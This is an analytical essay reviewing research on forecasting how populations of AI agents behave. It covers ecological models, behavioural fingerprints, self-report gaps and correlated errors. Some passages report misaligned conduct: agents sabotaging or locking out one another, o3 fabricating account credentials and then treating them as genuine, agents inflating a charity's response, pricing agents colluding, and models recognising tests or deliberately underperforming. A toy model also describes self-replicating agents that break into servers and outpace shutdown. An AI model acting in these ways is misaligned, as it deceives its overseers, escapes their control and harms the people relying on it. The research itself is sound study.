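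Models tend to change in consistent directions because developers change them on purpose and often want the same things. When a fine-tuned model had a different licence from its parent, 84 per cent of the changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Models also tended to lose other languages and keep English. These findings concern labels, and a model can keep its parent's labels while behaving quite differently. But if developers change dispositions in the same purposeful way, their goals may predict a new model's dispositions better than its ancestry does.

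Fine-tuning can also change a model faster than mutation changes most organisms. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and measured how far its DNA moved. Training on ten problems moved it by 0.69 and training on 10,000 moved it by 0.80, so ten problems were enough to produce most of the change. The DNA kept its broad pattern, which suggests that light fine-tuning leaves much of a model's general behaviour intact, but this doesn't show which dispositions survive.

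Animals rarely inherit traits that their parents acquired during life. An AI agent can inherit what an earlier one learned, because an owner can copy the earlier agent's memory files into it, and developers can train a new model on text that the current one has produced. Some language models from companies other than OpenAI have wrongly told users that they were ChatGPT, apparently because their training data included ChatGPT's answers. Because of this kind of inheritance, which biologists call Lamarckian, an agent's recent experience is relevant to predicting how its successors will behave, but a family tree of models doesn't include that experience.

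Traits can also move between unrelated lines. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's outputs, which requires no access to the second model's weights. The nearest equivalent in biology is horizontal gene transfer, through which a bacterium can acquire antibiotic resistance from another species. A distilled model in effect has two parents, one that supplied its weights and one that supplied examples of behaviour. Developers can also merge the weights of several models. Both practices turn the family tree into a network, so a model may have no single nearest relative.

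Distillation doesn't necessarily erase a model's origins. Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's models still appeared near other Qwen models in Wu and colleagues' map. But that map reflects general answers to benchmark questions, so a model could acquire a specific habit, such as a readiness to refuse certain requests, without moving far on the map.

Selection works through people's decisions about which models to fund, use and copy. A company can run a million copies of a new model on the day it is released and withdraw them all the next day, whereas even a very successful animal species spreads only as fast as it breeds. A company can also bring back a model it has withdrawn. Yax and colleagues point out that the ancestors of living species are usually extinct, while an ancestral model such as Mistral 7B may still be in use alongside its descendants. A forecaster therefore can't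 assume that newer models have replaced older ones.

### What counts as one individual

Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Botanists can reasonably describe it as one organism, but whether to count one individual or 47,000 depends on the question. A disease that attacks the roots threatens the whole grove, but cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing.

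AI systems raise the same problem with more possible answers. The individual might be the model, the conversation, the agent with its memory, a character that the weights can produce, or all the running copies of a model together. These boundaries can cross, because one set of weights can support thousands of characters, and a company can move a character to new weights by reusing its instructions and memory. Similarly, fruit growers graft branches from one apple variety onto the roots of another, producing a tree with two sets of genes.

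The right unit for forecasting depends on what the agents share. If an attacker finds a phrase that makes a model ignore its instructions, every agent running that model may be vulnerable, so the relevant unit is the model's weights. But if two companies give agents on the same model opposite aims, as researchers did with the three Claude agents that sabotaged one another, each agent is a separate unit.

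The choice of unit can change the answer in game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. In a single round of the earlier example, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Between strangers, cheating earns more whatever the partner does. But if an agent knows that its partner is a copy of itself and will make the same choice with probability *q*, it can expect 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from cheating. Cooperation therefore looks better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

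Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. One side holds that an agent's own choice is evidence about what its copy will do, and that a sensible agent uses all its evidence. The other replies that the choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything, so cheating earns 1 or 2 more whatever the copy does. A forecaster can leave the dispute open, but has to find out how the agents in question behave when they know they are facing a copy, which tests against strangers may not reveal.

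A language model's behaviour may depend on what it takes itself to be, whereas the aspen Pando grows the same way whatever botanists call it. A model that identifies with its weights might resist being replaced by a newer version. One that identifies with a whole line of models might treat replacement as a normal stage in its development, and one that identifies with a character might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. Instructions and the tone of a conversation can shift this self-description, so two agents with the same weights and the same goal could act differently. Where that happens, a forecaster has to measure what each agent takes itself to be, along with its other dispositions.

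### What ecology adds beyond vocabulary

Ecologists' equations for populations whose members affect one another can be useful even where the comparison with species fails. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), an article in *npj Complexity* from the research institute RAND, proposes assessing AI risk with indicators from theoretical ecology. It derives three of these indicators from models of populations and ecosystems.

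In a textbook model of a single population, the population grows at rate *r* when it is small and levels off at the size its resources can support. After a small disturbance, the gap between the population's size and that level shrinks in proportion to *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *t* is time. The gap halves every 0.69/*r* days, which is about a week when *r* is 0.1 per day and about ten weeks when it is 0.01. Slower recovery can therefore be an ecological indicator that a population is close to a tipping point, even if its size still looks normal. Recovery time could also be measured for AI agents, for example by recording how long a market of agents takes to settle after a brief outage.

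In both settings, slower recovery is an imperfect warning of a tipping point. A large shock can push a population over the tipping point without recovery slowing first, and recovery can slow for harmless reasons. Measuring recovery also requires a record of comparable disturbances to the same population. If providers update their models every few weeks, a change in recovery time may only be a result of the updates.

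Ecology also has a more precise idea of diversity, called response diversity. Several species may do the same job in an ecosystem, such as pollinating a crop, but they are a safeguard only if they react differently to a drought or disease. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) applies the idea to AI and argues that the number of agents, providers or model families is a poor guide to whether a population will fail all at once.

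*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses a third ecological idea, a balance of additions and losses, to work out when a population of agents that acquire their own resources would grow. An example with invented numbers reproduces its central result. Suppose each of *N* agents has a probability *p* per day of breaking into a server and starting one new agent there, and defenders shut down 4 per cent of agents a day. The expected daily change is *N*(*p* − 0.04). If agents work alone, *p* is the same for any *N*, and the population grows only if each agent is capable enough for *p* to exceed 0.04.

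Now suppose agents help one another, so that *p* rises with their number according to *p* = 0.1 × *N*/(*N* + 100). Additions then equal losses when *N* is about 67. A population of 50 dies out and a population of 100 grows, although the agents in both are equally capable. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, and it occurs in animals that hunt or defend themselves in groups.

The calculation needs the whole curve relating success to group size, and testing one agent gives only one point on it. *Ecology of AI Agents* uses a toy model for that curve, so it can't give the critical size for real agents. It proposes that developers deploy gradually larger populations, measure how capability grows at each step, and estimate the critical size before reaching it.

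## Measuring the disposition of a single agent

Related models give only a first guess at a model's behaviour. To forecast a group, researchers have to measure how likely each agent is to take each action in the situations it will meet, which consist largely of what the other agents have just done. The number of possible situations grows quickly. If an agent interacts with three others that each either cooperate or don't, there are four possible counts of cooperators after one round, 16 sequences of counts after two and 4,096 after six. Baumann and Starnini, who study agents in networks, therefore ask which parts of an agent's response a forecaster has to measure. Other researchers have simplified the setting until they could test every case, relied on models' self-reports, or observed agents at work for months.

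### Behavioural fingerprints

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested every case in three simple games. In each round, a player either cooperates or defects (puts itself first). It then learns how many opponents cooperated, but not which ones.

- In the **public goods game**, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double in value and everyone shares them equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back only half a unit, yet all four earn 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
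- In the **collective risk game**, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. A player who doesn't contribute gains 1 more.
- In the **common pool game**, players harvest a stock that regrows. Restraint keeps it full, but a single round in which everyone harvests intensively destroys it for good.

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model the rules and ask for a strategy in words. The prompt calls for an attitude, using one of four words for concern with the group (such as "altruistic") or one of four for concern with oneself (such as "opportunistic").
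2. The same model turns its description into a program that reads the history of the game and returns a move. The researchers replace programs that crash but keep those with poor logic, since poor logic is part of the model's behaviour.
3. They run the program against every possible opponent history in a four-player game of seven rounds. There is one empty history before the first round, four histories before the second, 16 before the third, and so on up to 4,096 before the seventh, which makes 5,461 in all.
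4. Some programs choose at random, so the researchers repeat each history 30 times and record how often the program cooperates.

The resulting list of 5,461 numbers between 0 and 1 is the strategy's behavioural fingerprint. Writing the strategy in words first separates a model's intentions from its programming skill, and people can read the program before anyone uses it. Willis and colleagues collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are small, cheap models in their families. To save money, they limited the models to brief reasoning.

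Two of Claude's strategies for the public goods game, each the closest to the centre of its set, illustrate how to read a fingerprint. The altruistic strategy cooperates in the first round. After that, it cooperates with probability 1 if two or three opponents cooperated in the previous round, 0.7 if one did, and 0.25 if none did. The individualistic strategy defects in the first two rounds and the last. In the other rounds, it cooperates with probability 0.5 if three opponents cooperated in the previous round, 0.25 if two did, and 0 otherwise.

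Averaged over all 5,461 histories, the altruistic program cooperates about 74 per cent of the time and the individualistic one about 5 per cent. But four copies of the altruistic program cooperate in every round, because each always faces three cooperators, and four copies of the individualistic one never cooperate. Most of the histories in a fingerprint don't arise in either group, so the average can be a poor guide to how a group will behave. A forecaster needs the entries for the histories that do arise.

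### How the three models differed

Willis and colleagues compare sets of fingerprints with two main measures. The first is spread, which is the average distance between pairs of fingerprints in a set, divided by the average distance between lists of random numbers from 0 to 1. A spread of 0 means all the strategies behave identically, and a spread of 1 means they vary as much as random lists. Spread can exceed 1 because most programs give answers near 0 or 1, which lie further apart than random numbers do.

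The second measure, the separation between the two attitudes, is the distance between the average group-minded fingerprint and the average self-interested one, divided by the typical distance of a strategy from the average for its attitude. At a separation of 1, changing the attitude in the prompt shifts average behaviour about as far as a single strategy typically lies from that average.

| Game | Model | Cooperation, group-minded | Cooperation, self-interested | Separation |
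|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude | 68% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Public goods | Gemini | 39% | 14% | 0.9 |
| Public goods | GPT | 67% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Collective risk | Claude | 79% | 19% | 1.7 |
| Collective risk | Gemini | 70% | 22% | 1.3 |
| Collective risk | GPT | 91% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Common pool | Claude | 51% | 28% | 0.7 |
| Common pool | Gemini | 33% | 12% | 0.6 |
| Common pool | GPT | 67% | 15% | 1.4 |

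All three models followed the instruction, but Gemini's behaviour depended on it least. In the public goods game, Gemini's average group-minded strategy most resembled cooperating only after all three opponents had done so, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to cooperating after at least one had. In Granovetter's terms, Gemini's threshold was near three and the other models' thresholds were near one. A self-interested attitude also left less room for interpretation in this game. The spread was 0.6 to 0.8 for self-interested strategies and 1.3 for group-minded ones.

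The measures are biased towards the seventh round, which the table does not show. Three-quarters of the entries in a fingerprint concern that round, because most of the histories are there. Gemini's self-interested strategies cooperated far more than the other models' in every round of the public goods game except the last, and they were much more likely to open with cooperation. Willis and colleagues think this opening move largely explains why groups of these strategies do well, but it is only one of the fingerprint's 5,461 entries.

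The method also requires a game with two possible moves and anonymous players, and the agent must fix its strategy in advance, whereas a deployed agent can send messages, use tools and change its strategy. Willis and colleagues then ran the strategies in groups of up to 256 and warn that fingerprints taken with four players may not describe behaviour in groups that large.

### What models say about themselves

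Questionnaires take much less effort to run. A researcher shows a model statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" and asks how much it agrees. The most common questionnaires measure the Big Five, which are broad human traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Models' answers predict their behaviour poorly, but that might only mean human traits are the wrong ones to ask about.

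*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 new questions about habits peculiar to language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and its answers hardly changed between runs. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. The correlation between self-description and rated behaviour averaged 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For caution, the trait with the most reliable human ratings, it was −0.14. Only wordiness showed much of a link, at 0.40. These figures are imprecise because they come from just 25 models, but the upper end of the uncertainty range for the average is 0.18, so a strong general link is unlikely.

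Questions about a specific task predict a model's behaviour better than general personality questions do, but mainly when the model answers them in the same conversation as the task. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task and then gave them that task in the same conversation. Across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with others whatever the facts), the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour averaged 0.40, about as high as for people. The Big Five personality traits predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation, and the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models had apparently acted in line with their answers because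 those answers were still in the conversation.

A forecaster could still use such a questionnaire after checking, for each model and task, that the answers match what the model does in a fresh conversation. But that check already requires measuring the behaviour.

### Long observation in the AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the organisation Sage, gives about ten models from several companies their own computers, a group chat and a goal, and lets them work for days or weeks while the public watches. One week the goal was to take personality tests. In an interview, Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky, who works on the project, says the Claude models decided beforehand what personality they had and picked answers to match. According to AI Digest's *Take a bunch of personality tests!*, a record that a Claude model wrote, OpenAI's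 o3 answered "neutral" to every question. Tekofsky thinks that only Gemini 2.5 took the tests properly, by consulting its memory of what it had done. These different approaches may help explain why models' questionnaire scores are a poor guide to their behaviour.

Watching the agents work has been more informative. In a separate trial, Tekofsky asked several models with blank memories to open a Twitter account. The Claude models declined, some on ethical grounds, while o3 invented a username and password and reported them as real. A short test could have caught that fabrication, but the village's older records also showed what o3 did afterwards in such cases. It forgot that it had made the data up, came up with explanations for why the data existed, and went on to treat it as genuine.

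Small errors can also grow as agents pass them on. During a week when agents were working to reduce global poverty, a charity politely declined a tool they had built. One agent reported that the charity had reviewed the tool and thanked them. The others repeated this in emails to more charities, and after about 20 messages they were saying that the tool was in use around the world. No single step distorted the facts much, so a test of one step would have found little wrong.

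Much of this behaviour depends on an agent's memory, which agents in the AI Village write for themselves. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* gives the example of Gemini, which often blamed faulty software for its own missed clicks. Once its notes listed 37 software faults, it counted the next missed click as the 38th, and a single correction from a person had little effect against that many entries. Long-running agents have also done things that fresh copies of the same model refused to do. Tekofsky isn't sure why, and the project's staff had helped the long-running agents with some of those tasks. But if memory is the cause, tests of a fresh copy would be a poor guide to how an agent behaves after months of work.

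Long observation can reveal slow changes and rare situations that a tester wouldn't think to create. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes how Gemini 2.5 began to issue orders and assign blame after it made itself the coordinator of a team. But nobody can rerun months of observation with one detail changed, and because the models influence one another, an observer can't easily tell a model's own tendency from a response to the others. Public messages can also mislead. TIME (2026) reports that a Gemini model insulted two competitors in its private log and vowed to "get them", then congratulated them in the chat. Tekofsky uses such observations to generate hypotheses, and they can support little more without controlled tests.

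### From one agent to a group

Experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggest that a good measurement of a lone agent may be of little help in predicting how a group of such agents will behave, even when all of them are identical.

One of them is a hidden-profile task, in which the decisive facts were scattered among four agents. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100 per cent on every model. Over 400 runs per model, groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time on Mythos 5 and 17 to 36 per cent of the time on the others. If a majority means at least three votes out of four, agents voting by coin toss would have chosen the better option in 31 per cent of runs. Most models' groups therefore did little better than chance or worse, and models with almost the same solo score differed by up to 68 percentage points in groups.

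The solo test measures whether an agent can weigh the facts. In a group, an agent also has to notice that it alone holds a decisive fact, mention it and press the point, and the others have to take a lone dissenter seriously. Groups of people fail this way too, because discussion tends to settle on what everyone already knows.

Researchers can measure how an agent responds to others without building a whole group. In Anthropic's unreliable-informant test, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that this might happen. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would sooner or later contradict honest reports. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time however often the scout lied, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent as the lies became more frequent.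 The test is close to what a forecaster needs because it measures how an agent's behaviour changes with what others do, but scripted scouts don't react to the agent as real companions would.

The informant test also rewards an agent for doubting a source that disagrees with the others, while the hidden-profile test rewards it for listening to one. A single trust score can't predict both results, so a forecaster has to measure when the agent trusts a source as well as how much. Training a model to be more suspicious might improve one result and worsen the other.

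The third experiment was the conflict over the programming language. Anthropic sorted the four-hour episodes by outcome. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stop. Otherwise, it was unresolved when time ran out. Nearly all episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were unresolved. Most conflicts with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

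These categories describe only how an episode ended, and a peaceful ending could follow a damaging fight. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by testing which language performed best, and the losing agents abandoned what their users had asked for.

The persistence that led to escalation in the group would have looked like a strength in a lone agent with the same task, because it would have had no other agents to fight. Anthropic concludes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus isn't proof, but that the models lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". Questions about trust or cooperation would measure what a model understands, but not whether it acts on that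 understanding unprompted. All the agents in these experiments were Claude models, so the size of the gap between understanding and behaviour may differ for other model families.

### Changes of prompt, setting and generation

A disposition measured in a test is useful only if it also holds in the setting where the agent will work. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning seems to have little effect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) scored how similar answers from 42 models were in general content, and found an average of 0.82 between answers to the same prompt and 0.78 between answers to different wordings of it. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested a specific tendency, how often models choose to deal with a particular subject first, and found no reliable change in four models across 262 reworded prompts.

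A small change in meaning can matter much more. Willis and colleagues tested whether each of their eight attitude words produced strategies closer to those from similar words than to those from opposite ones. Seven did in every game, but in the common pool game, all three models' strategies for "collective" were closer to the selfish set than to the rest of the group-minded set. Users would probably think that asking for a "collective" strategy was the same as asking for a "prosocial" one.

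Settings outside the prompt can matter even more. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of harmful answers. The copies were then tested on unrelated questions about whether they would take more resources, access or influence than a task needed. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the share of acceptable replies fell by about one percentage point if the model reasoned before answering, a change within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same copy's score fell by 30 points. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an agent can pass a test under one reasoning setting and behave quite differently under another.

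Kaplan also measured how much a result varies when nothing has changed. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the smallest change the method could reliably detect was about 3 points when the model reasoned and 6.5 points when it didn't. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. This precision matters most near a tipping point. Kaplan's experiments used two small models and deliberately harmful training, so they don't show how often dispositions change in ordinary use.

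A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. A forecaster therefore has to date every measurement and repeat it.

Some traits seem to persist from one model generation to the next. Tekofsky found successive Claude Opus and Sonnet models very alike in the village, whereas among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o was flattering, o3 was inventive and GPT-5 was much blander. But models with a similar manner can still behave differently in groups. When Anthropic set up to 80 agents to build a computer game together, those on Sonnet 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but completed few. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, largely by keeping to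 their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and completed most of their changes.

New models also do not improve steadily in every respect. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more discouraging or moralising in its replies. It judged Mythos 5 slightly less well behaved than Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than an Opus model. Trends across earlier generations therefore do not reliably predict how the next one will behave.

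### Agents that recognise a test

All these measurements assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest.

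The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such mentions made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios.

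*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, indicates how large the error might be. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent otherwise. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in a fifth of test runs, the test would give an unsafe rate of 36 per cent, 3 points below the rate in real use. For a model that always recognised a test, the error would be 15 points. But the difference may have another cause, since the tasks that look most like tests may also be those where the danger is most obvious.

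A forecaster can't correct for this by assuming that models always behave better in tests. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that telling models they were being evaluated made them distort information less and take fewer risky steps, but also made them slightly more likely to underperform on purpose. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models do, so some of its improvement over them in test scores might come from recognizing tests better. Mythos 5 doesn't always reveal its awareness of a test in its written reasoning, so counting such mentions gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes one.

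Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real work for a test. Tekofsky reports that Gemini 3 kept concluding it was in an evaluation or a simulation while working in the AI Village, where its emails went to real people. An agent that makes this mistake may behave in the market or network being forecast as it does in tests.

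## Agents that behave alike, and why averages then mislead

Even if we measure one agent perfectly, we still have to work out how a group of them will behave. Simple forecasts usually assume that agents' errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make another agent more or less likely to make it. Suppose each of 1,000 trading agents has a 10 per cent chance of making a bad trade on a given day. If their errors are independent, about 100 agents will make a bad trade on an average day, and the number will be between 80 and 120 on about 97 days in 100.

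Insurers rely on the same reasoning when they cover fires in houses scattered across a country, but it fails for floods in 1,000 houses on one flood plain. Agents that share a model are like the houses on the flood plain, because a prompt or news story that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest.

### The effective number of independent agents

Let *v* be the variance of one agent's choice, which measures how much it varies, and let *ρ* be the correlation between two agents' choices. With *N* agents, the variance of the share that acts is

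*v*[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] / *N*

For independent agents this is just *v*/*N*, so it shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as that of the *N* correlated ones:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it to correct for neighbours giving similar answers. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 agents count as 1,000/200.8, or about 5 independent agents. Ten agents count as 3.6, and a million count as slightly fewer than 5, because *N*<sub>eff</sub> can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Even a correlation of 0.01, which a small test could easily miss, reduces 1,000 agents to the equivalent of 91. Kokotajlo makes a similar point without the formula in the "few minds" objection.

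Real models are often more alike than this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent for a simulated panel with independent errors. Only a small part of the gap between the real and simulated panels was due to some pairs being hard for everyone.

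*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. At that correlation, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

Conversation can make agents more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small Qwen model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. On hard arithmetic problems, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Thirty agents ended up with only as much variety as about 1.8 independent agents would have, or about 1.2 on multiple-choice questions. Some of this convergence was useful, since more agents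 switched from wrong answers to right ones than the reverse. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing models from different families raised the limit on variety.

### The average and the extreme

Correlation changes how far a single day's outcome can depart from the average, but not the average itself. If each of 1,000 agents makes a bad trade on 10 per cent of days, the long-run average is 100 bad trades a day, however closely the agents resemble one another. The table compares three invented populations with this average. The last two also have the same correlation, 0.2, and so the same effective number, 5.

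| How the agents are linked | Average per day | Bad trades on particular days |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 100 | 80 to 120 on about 97% of days |
| On 36% of days, some news gives each agent a 28% chance of a bad trade; on other days there is no risk | 100 | About 280 on 36% of days, none on the rest |
| On 20% of days, all agents make the same choice; on other days they are independent | 100 | All 1,000 on 2% of days, none on 18%, about 100 on 80% |

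A market that can absorb 400 bad trades would almost never fail in the second population but would fail about one day in 50 in the third. The effective number therefore indicates that large swings are possible, but not how large they can get. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses copying like that in the last row to show that the behaviour of majority votes also depends on the form of the correlation as well as its strength.

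Kohli's panel shows the same excess of extreme results. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Financial regulators care most about the worst outcomes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) studies expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, for agents that share a model. It derives a minimum for this loss that a firm cannot get below by adding more agents.

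### Copies of one model

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments suggest how alike agents can be when they share a model and a prompt. In an early version of the game-building task, 18 of the 30 agents that started work at the same moment named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop", although almost any name would have done. Two agents picked at random therefore had at least a 35 per cent chance of choosing the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half chose a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light.

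Matching story titles do no harm, but the same tendency can badly hurt a group when timing matters. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk to one another, they all adopted the same strategy and defected in the same round, which sharply reduced their rewards. Suppose ten agents each cooperate in nine rounds out of ten. Average cooperation is 90 per cent whether they take turns defecting or all defect at once, but if they all defect at once, nobody cooperates in that round.

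In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests make sense for an agent whose rivals make few, so a test of one agent could make the tactic look harmless.

Similar agents can also benefit at other people's expense, as in Anthropic's pricing game, where they colluded with or without a private channel. One argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The usual argument for competition assumes that a seller gains by undercutting. If four sellers with costs of 10 share 100 customers equally at a price of 15, each earns 125, while one that drops its price to 14.99 and wins every customer earns 499. The seller loses that gain if the others cut their prices at the same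 time, as copies of one model may well do. Sellers running on different models may behave differently. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers with equal costs would also match one another, at a price near 10.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to resemble one another much more than people in the same situation would.

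A direct comparison with people supports this expectation. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 models to answer open questions, such as naming a letter or a city. Two copies of a model agreed 72 per cent of the time when the rules rewarded a match, compared with 31 per cent for two people. When the rules instead rewarded different answers, copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time and people only 4 per cent. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

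The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but two identical reasoners can choose the same obscure answer. To give different answers without communicating, agents must either differ already or choose at random. Models differed more often when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list many valid answers and pick one randomly. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also helped them differ but made them worse at matching.

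### Likeness across model families

Using several providers helps only if their models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from the same model were only a little more similar, averaging above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

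Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study compared these scores with an unfair baseline, the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are close to 0.1. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, so a comparison of time to a river and one of time to a thief can score above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median score of 0.70 to 0.72 for pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, so some excess similarity remains. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has yet measured whether the models' answers are more alike than people's.

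Neither study gives a value of *ρ* for the formula. A text similarity of 0.8 is not the same as a correlation of 0.8 between choices, since agents could write alike but trade differently. Studies of errors are more useful here. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models and found that two models from the same company were about 7 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer than two from different companies. More accurate models also tended to share more errors.

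Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, also found the link with ability in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The rest of their trading was more strongly correlated in more capable pairs of models, while sharing a provider made no clear difference. Seven models form only 21 pairs, which may be too few to detect a provider effect as small as the one in the larger study. Both results suggest that buying from a second provider gives limited protection if both providers sell highly capable models.

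Whether this similarity does harm depends on the information the agents share. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which agents running on one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As agents replaced the random traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then showed every agent false comments that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, with instructions to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. A correlation measured on an ordinary day may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when every agent receives the same false information.

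### Telling agents that they are alike

Agents can also behave differently when they know they are alike. As the earlier calculation showed, an agent that expects its partner to make the same choice may do better by cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether models act on this reasoning. They told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and asked each model for ten decisions at every score.

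Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. The other three behaved quite differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, treating its partner as a separate decision-maker.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.
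- GPT-4o mixed the two choices at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

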